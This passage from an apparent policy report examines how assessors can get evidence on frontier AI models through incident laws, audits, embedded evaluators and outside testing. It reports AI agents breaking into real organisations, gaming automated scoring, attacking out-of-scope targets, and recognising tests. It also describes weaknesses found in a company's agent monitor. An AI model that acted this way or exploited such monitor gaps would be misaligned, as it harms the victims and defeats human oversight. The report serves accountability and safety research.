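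Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal or the companies that Anthropic's and Google's models reached, so only the fourth definition could apply. There is no sign that Anthropic's and Google's models deceived their developers, and the agent on the Medicare portal does not seem to have done so either.

It is less clear whether the law required a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the automatic scoring, and the test was supposed to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could dispute whether a scoring program counts as "monitoring" and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, then, California's law required a report on at most one of these cases, the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already made public.

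The EU's code of practice is a better fit. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one was hurt. It is unclear whether the code covers OpenAI's research model, because the AI Act is written for models that companies put on the European market, and this one was not for sale anywhere.

Deadlines also start only when a company finds out about an incident, so no deadline would have shortened the months before Anthropic found its break-ins. California's final law counts 15 days from discovery, although the analysis for the Legislature describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to postpone a report by continuing to investigate. The 72 hours might also begin when an engineer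 notices something, as at OpenAI in May, rather than when a senior manager understands it.

The Medicare case illustrates the problem for other countries. OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified, California would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, and a 72-hour rule would have required one by 15 August. OpenAI emailed Australia on 10 September. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those the state may share it with.

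### Reports about models in internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. This part of the law comes closest to covering the information that assessors lack.

The duty has several weaknesses. The company can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to the schedule. The company only has to send a summary of the assessments it has made, so a company that makes few assessments reports little. The law also does not count faster AI research as a catastrophic risk. If a company found that AI had doubled the speed of its research, it would have to report that number only if it formed part of an assessment of a risk such as losing control of a model.

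Outsiders will see almost none of this. California must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law omits them from the list of documents the state may share and from the yearly report. New York may share its summaries with other government bodies. New York and Illinois may include in their yearly reports any information they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so either state could publish, for example, how many companies had assessed a particular risk and how many had found it serious.

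New York's act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts the internal-use reports from disclosure "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone may cite this error to request a summary, although the state could probably still refuse on other grounds, such as trade secrets.

### What a regulator may pass on

A panel could ask a regulator for the evidence instead of asking the company. Under the present rules, it would usually get nothing.

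Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission can exchange this information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. This exception does not seem to cover an international panel, which is not a regulator. The EU has a nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, but a nominee who had read a confidential model report could not use it to correct the draft.

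California may send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. CalMatters reports that even these recipients may get the reports only after companies have removed what they call trade secrets. Illinois has a similar list of recipients.

New York's wording is broader. It allows the state to share reports and summaries with "other governmental entities" and does not limit these to American ones. That might include the UK AI Security Institute, a part of the British government that Bengio and colleagues list as providing staff for the Safety Report's secretariat. A New York official would have to choose to share the material, and the institute would presumably have to keep it secret. The Safety Report's writers might then learn that a claim in their draft was wrong but be unable to cite the reason.

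### What yearly totals can show

The usual compromise on incidents is for the state to report them as an anonymous total. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first report by this method on 1 January 2027, New York's reports begin a year later, and Illinois has until 1 January 2029. The law sends the reports to state politicians, but California also lists them in an online register, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The register has a column for links, so an assessment panel should be able to read the first report.

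On the states' forms, developers give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A useful yearly report would count incidents by each of these. It could also show roughly how long incidents had gone unnoticed, because the state knows when each report arrived and the developer had at most 15 days to file it after discovering the incident. None of the laws requires a yearly report this detailed, and with only a handful of incidents a breakdown might identify the developer.

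Adding the states' totals would count some incidents more than once, because developers will often have to report the same incident in all three. If California counts 5 incidents one year, New York 4 and Illinois 3, the number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from 5, if the two shorter lists contain nothing new, to 12, if the lists do not overlap. Nobody can match entries across the lists using anonymous totals, which also rules out the capture–recapture method.

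A fall in the number of reported incidents might not mean that fewer occurred. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and a company that complied this way might no longer send its reports to the state. New York would still require a copy of those reports.

A total of zero would be especially easy to misread, because under the four definitions California could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for a year in which models broke into several real organisations.

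### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read these documents on site and take no copies.

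Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. The report must explain how the auditor worked, what kind of information the company provided, and where the company departed from the law's requirements. A panel could cite all of this, and the audits would be the first regular outside check on whether developers follow their own frameworks.

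The auditor checks whether a company complies, not whether its models are dangerous, so a company that perfectly follows a weak framework could still get a good report. The auditor does not have to repeat any model tests. The audit covers the duties to publish documents and assess risks, but not the duty to report incidents. Assessors should therefore treat a clean audit as evidence that a system card describes the company's process honestly, not as confirmation of the test results.

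New York also considered audits, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of the law left them out, along with whistleblower protections.

### China's filings

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies do this before launch. Like the American laws, the measures leave a gap for unreleased models, because they do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China.

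The filings could contain useful evidence, including the sources of the training data and the results of tests with dangerous questions. The tests focus more on content, such as political subjects, discrimination and privacy violations, than on biological weapons or loss of control. The authorities publish the names of the registered services but not the assessments, so a panel can learn little more from the list than which services have passed the procedure.

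### Voluntary schemes for an international audience

The most usable official reporting scheme may be a voluntary one. In 2025, the OECD began collecting reports on how companies follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for advanced AI. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round. They answered the same questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and transparency, and the OECD published their answers in full.

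A panel can cite these reports and compare the companies question by question, but the answers mostly describe procedures. A company may say that it tests models with outside experts without saying what the experts found. Companies answer in their own words and decide how much detail to give, and the OECD does not verify the answers. The reports therefore show what companies claim to do, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous the models are.

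The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is newer and less developed, and it is not legally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord will help international assessors only if the companies or their auditors publish the audit findings.

### How much the laws have produced so far

At the end of 2026, a panel can learn very little from what the law makes developers report. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It made its first binding requests for information that month, and Article 78 protects confidential material in the answers. California has received reports for almost a year but has not had to publish any figures. An August 2026 copy of the state's register showed no early report, but none was due yet.

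New York's RAISE Act has not produced any developer reports yet either, because it takes effect only in January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Of the three states' incident totals, only California's first one can be ready in time for the UN Panel's comprehensive report in 2027.

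### Will companies just fill in the forms?

A common objection to mandatory disclosure is that companies' lawyers will reduce it to boilerplate. Under these laws, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is safer than a promise to stop training at a particular test score. Many frameworks were already too vague for outsiders to check before these laws existed. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

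All three states now forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about how they follow their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements matters because a statement can be true and still give the wrong impression. These specific prohibitions did not apply to a blog post published in 2024.

The maximum fines are low relative to large developers' revenue. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for each violation after the first. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. The EU can fine companies up to 3%. Honest mistakes are exempt if the statement was reasonable at the time, which is fair and probably encourages companies to keep correcting their model cards.

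Penalties for false statements also work only when a statement is specific enough to be proven false. "The model scored 0.77" is easier to disprove than "we found moderate uplift." Assessors should therefore give a specific claim more weight when it appears in a legally required document than when it appears in a blog post, but they should give a general claim little extra weight for appearing in one.

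Someone also has to discover the falsehood, and in each state only the attorney general can sue. The best evidence will often be inside the company. California and Illinois protect employees whose work covers safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Both states also let staff at large developers raise concerns anonymously inside the company. From 2027, California's attorney general must also publish anonymized totals of employees' reports for the legislature. Those totals could give a panel a first hint of how often safety staff believe their company has broken the law.

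## Testing by outsiders under agreement with developers

None of the three American state laws gives outsiders a right to test a model before its release. METR and the UK AI Security Institute do such testing only with the developer's agreement. Tests under these agreements have produced some of the most informative results on frontier models, but the developer usually decides how much the testers see and for how long.

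### How access is agreed

METR grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning from that time that nobody could reliably judge the model's dangers until ARC itself had tested the final version and trained it further. METR described its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as pilots of informal procedures. The companies gave it some non-public access and credits for running their models.

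The government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. The US body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute is not a regulator and cannot compel developers to provide a model. Taxpayers fund both institutes, but they still need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

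Outsiders rarely see the contracts between developers and evaluators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe them as bespoke and write that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Reuters saw one contract whose wording can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The best-documented terms are more recent and come from evaluators that have begun to publish their own.

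### What the UK institute found in unreleased models

In April 2026, the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. The model completed the institute's simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

A single success shows that a model can do the exercise, so even 3 out of 10 is strong evidence of the ability. The improvement is much less certain, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. An assessor can safely report that Mythos Preview could complete the exercise, but not that the later version is twice as good. Ordinary customers could not have tested this themselves, because Anthropic did not sell the model to the public.

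The institute also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. The model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a customer repeated this test on the released Astra and the model attacked nothing, the customer could not tell whether it had kept to its task or a safeguard had stopped it. The institute could tell, because it ran the test without those safeguards. Its figure does not show how often Astra would make such attacks in ordinary work, because the institute chose the task and customers have the safeguards. The figure is most relevant to what might happen if the safeguards failed, or if a developer used such a model internally without them.

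### What testers learn inside a company

Some dangers depend less on the model than on how a company supervises it. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first *embedded assessment* of a frontier developer, meaning that outsiders get roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents.

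The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. A flaw in how the system labelled activity could make it much less likely to monitor an agent. The system also failed to monitor helper agents started by other agents, and some basic tricks for fooling the monitor worked very reliably. METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer could not have looked for it, because the monitoring system is not part of any product. But METR's account covers only part of the protection, because it does not mention any test of how staff responded to the monitor's alarms.

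METR used a cheaper method to compare Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It sent them a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the answers contained information not in public documents. METR found, for instance, that the companies differ in how thoroughly they track their use of computing power, which affects whether they would notice an agent using it without permission. A questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but the answers are still the companies' own claims.

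Inside access also lets outsiders study a model while it is still in training. Developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model from different stages of training, but customers get only a finished version. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 which found that, during one part of training, the share of cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Someone with only the final model could detect this problem if they could read its reasoning, but could not see when it began or which training might have caused it.

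Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so even a very good test of the final version would have come too late.

### The September pledges and the terms that followed

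In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous at first. On 5 October both were still seeking strict control over publication, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic objected that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. Both companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor, a reasonable fear when the same few organisations work with several developers.

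Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the tiers and their publication rules.

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contain many of the terms. Four of the arrangements at the two companies are specific enough to compare.

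| Assessment | What the evaluator gets | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, ongoing | Six staff with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | Material for reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
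| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Six staff with access to selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, even of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

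Anthropic has come close to keeping its pledge with METR, but not yet with its other evaluators. OpenAI has not come close to keeping its pledge, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but reaches the same conclusion about the pledge.

Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.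 OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it would find hardest to predict, such as an engineer's opinion that a safeguard doesn't work.

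Staff may also hesitate to speak for fear of losing their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, interviews will be less useful even where the contract allows them.

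The other two assessments at OpenAI have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It may well make models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an independent check, so an assessor should not count the four firms' work as equivalent.

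Who pays also varies. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. It also cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Accenture's findings would deserve more caution than METR's, even if Accenture's staff are equally competent.

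### Can evaluators be independent if they can lose their access?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. By contrast, a US bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a bad report, nor can a nuclear power plant dismiss the inspectors its regulator stations there.

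Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties could make evaluators sympathetic to a company even if they had a legal right of access. Evaluators from another organisation could check their findings.

METR's published findings are the best argument against Gyges's pessimism. It reported that Anthropic's research had accelerated, which was awkward for the company. METR also spent three weeks at Anthropic in March and found an embarrassing list of weaknesses, and the company later gave it more access. A developer that removed a well-known evaluator after a critical report would attract a lot of attention, especially so soon after promising to host one.

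A developer can usually retaliate against an outside tester without revoking its access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If OpenAI disliked the first report, it could offer narrower access for the second or take a long time to agree on terms. Neither would look like retaliation, and Transluce might struggle to prove that it was.

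Published assessments can give a misleading picture even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose developers agree to ten assessments, four of which find serious problems, and block publication of two of those four. The public sees eight reports, two of them critical, so the rate of serious problems appears to be 25% instead of 40%. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication. Such exit clauses might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but without a public record of every assessment begun, they would make the published results look better than the full set.

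As a partial remedy for OpenAI's control over access, Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive an unredacted report, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance rather than an outside body. Publishing the refusals is probably the stronger protection, because it lets readers judge how much OpenAI's decisions shaped the result.

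A government institute may be somewhat safer, since a developer has more to lose by offending a government than by offending a small non-profit. But the UK institute has no legal right to test, so a developer could still give it the next model later, or with fewer safeguards switched off.

### Proposals for stronger access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues called this level the peak of current practice in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not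 yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies.

International assessors could state the level of each outside result they cite, so readers would know that an AAL-1 audit cannot rule out deception. The embedded assessments of late 2026 offer more access than was usual in January, but access alone does not qualify them as AAL-2. Goodfire's work, for example, does not cover OpenAI as a whole.

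The author list includes staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work if auditing spread, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report. These ties don't justify dismissing the proposal, since few other people have done this kind of testing, but they do strengthen the case for another of the paper's ideas, a body that checks the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

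Charnock and colleagues concentrate on access. They want evaluators to stay permanently, see what comparable employees see and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A developer that refused a request would have to give the evaluator a specific reason. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the system matures, to a government body. They recommend that evaluators first examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models remain *aligned*, meaning that they do what their developers intend. METR's arrangement at Anthropic already resembles this proposal, though it depends on Anthropic's consent.

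Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would take the final decision away from the developer. An independent verification organisation is a licensed expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Under their proposal, it would work as follows:

1. The verification organisation writes a plan before testing, with the question, the version of the system and the evidence it needs.
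2. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate to the risk.
3. The company may object and offer an alternative.
4. If they cannot agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
5. If evidence is still missing, the organisation can report that it was insufficient to reach a conclusion.

Without the last step, a company would benefit from withholding awkward evidence. The oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the result and its limits. Kalkar and colleagues would also use a common fund to separate those who pay for evaluations from those who conduct them.

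Kalkar and colleagues criticise embedding because they fear that evaluators who work inside a company on its terms will mostly answer the company's questions. They want more attention to harms in schools, workplaces and public services. That would make the system more useful to the UN Panel, which covers those subjects, but the few qualified evaluators would have more to cover.

Existing laws provide only parts of this. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as verifiers but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Until such a law passes, the arbitration authority could not compel anyone.

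### How the results reach an international assessment

An international panel usually sees these results only after the evaluator or the developer has published them. The panel can read about the method and the limits on access if the evaluator publishes a full report, but when a result appears only in a system card, the developer has chosen which findings to mention. The UK institute's staff in the Safety Report's secretariat may know more from confidential tests, but the report cannot cite what they learned there.

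Even a full report may rest on evidence that nobody else can read. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on this material. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR noted that Anthropic's section on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A panel that cites such a review gets a second expert opinion on the evidence but still cannot check the evidence itself.

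Details can also disappear when one report summarises another. The 29.2% result for Astra came from a pre-release version tested on simulated targets with its cyber safeguards off, and it cannot be interpreted without those conditions. If an assessment reported only that "Astra attacks unauthorised targets in 29% of cases", readers would think that customers face this risk in ordinary use. But leaving the result out because customers cannot reproduce it would deprive governments of a clear warning about how the model behaves without its safeguards.

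The first reports from OpenAI's evaluators could be ready for the UN Panel's comprehensive report in 2027. Transluce starts in early December and should finish its on-site work in mid-January, and Apollo's four months should end in the spring. The Panel will be able to read what Transluce found in models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce's results on any internal-only model will go only to the board's committee, although an internal research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

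## Attempts to check developers' claims without their help

Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Researchers who work this way need no contract with the developer, so the developer can't choose their questions or edit their findings. But they see much less than an embedded evaluator and can't check many of the claims in a system card.

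### What each level of access can test

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what the tester can see.

| Access | What the tester has | Example of a claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to any question the tester sends | "The product refuses to write malware" |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same claim, with more efficient attacks |
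| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | "The model has no hidden knowledge of how to make a nerve agent" |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | "We removed virology papers from the training data" |

Black-box testing is much better at disproving a developer's claims than at confirming them. One piece of working malware refutes a claim that a model never produces any. But if a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the tester can only be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar requests (0.997^1000 is about 0.05). That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million requests, and the result doesn't cover kinds of request the tester didn't think of.

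White-box access allows stronger conclusions than black-box access. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can tell the model that the user is conservative or liberal and compare the answers. A white-box tester can also check whether the model's internal activity represents the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model can hardly tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for examining internal activity are still imperfect. Further training is more established, and training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training and reveal abilities that are normally hidden.

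*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box testing, partly because it shows how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough. To find out whether a chatbot gives pupils harmful advice, a school should test the product with its filters on, but a government that wants to know what would happen if the filters failed needs more than black-box access.

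Without the developer's help, outsiders get only black-box access to most closed models, but they have white-box access to models with downloadable weights. Researchers can partly get around this limit by using white-box methods to design an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, this produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Outsiders have no comparable workaround for training records, which they can study only if the developer publishes them.

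### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer keeps internal, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is only slightly more accessible, because the company restricts it to vetted partners. Outsiders can often test such a model only if a later product includes it, and by then the developer has already decided to release it.

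Even when a model is public, its safeguards can hide its capabilities, as they do with Fable 5. A tester can try to trick the model into answering, but the trick may make the answer worse, so a poor answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

Limited access to models mainly leads to false negatives, in which a test misses a danger that exists. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access would make these errors less common. Until outside testers have that access, assessors can trust a tester who finds a dangerous ability more than one who finds none.

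### Models that change or disappear

Repeating a test requires the same model, and developers often replace or alter their models within months. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test three times over 13 months. By the second round, a year after the first, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The remaining model kept its name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

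All the models in all three rounds favoured those graduates, so the general finding held despite the changes, although the numbers for particular models went out of date. Facchini also found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked. An international panel that publishes once a year should expect many of its test scores to describe models that have since changed.

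Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a model has changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how GPT-4o, acting as a judge, influences the preferences of other AI agents. The effect was strong in May 2026, but when the researchers repeated the experiment in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. A fault in the researchers' own software could also have produced the zeros, and only OpenAI has the records to show whether the model changed.

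Open weights solve this problem only for people who can run the model themselves. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. One of the eight had 675 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far too many for an ordinary computer. Sarkar also tried a DeepSeek model, which failed in all 27 recorded attempts. The most likely cause was a time limit in Sarkar's own software, but Sarkar could not confirm this because the service had since retired that model too.

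*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) suggests that companies let users choose an exact model version and keep old versions available for a reasonable period. Facchini proposes adding a version record to every answer. Keeping old models running takes up expensive chips, but a version record costs very little and reveals no trade secrets, so it is hard to see a good reason to withhold it.

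### Terms of use and the safe-harbour proposal

Testers of closed models also risk losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven companies. The terms of use for popular systems, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the work that had exposed weaknesses in AI models, such as getting around safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, without giving a warning or a reason. The lost subscription fees can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars.

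The threat also affects what researchers study. Longpre et al. report from conversations with colleagues that some choose milder problems to avoid trouble. Much of the research has focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because nobody can suspend a researcher's access to a downloaded copy. The models of a company with strict terms may therefore have fewer known flaws simply because fewer people have looked for them.

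Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company would try not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

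Longpre and colleagues would limit the protection to people who could later show that they had followed the rules, so that criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

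OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. The Federation of American Scientists reports that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, still said that few companies help outside researchers test their systems.

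For *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. They conclude that the terms would prohibit independent research on breaking safeguards. OpenAI also required its approval for work on national security, but they found no direct way to request it. They propose a standard research clause that companies could add to their terms, with ethical oversight of the projects it covers.

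In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that join promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and commissions their work, while Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before disclosing a vulnerability. Neither company answered CyberScoop's questions.

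Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice. The idea deserves support, but it would only stop companies from punishing people who test safeguards. It would not give researchers access to models with the safeguards switched off, or to unreleased or retired models.

### Hidden harnesses and differing scores

A system card may give a model's score without the full harness that produced it. An outsider who gets a lower score then can't tell whether the company exaggerated or used better tools. Three results from 2026 show how widely honest scores can differ.

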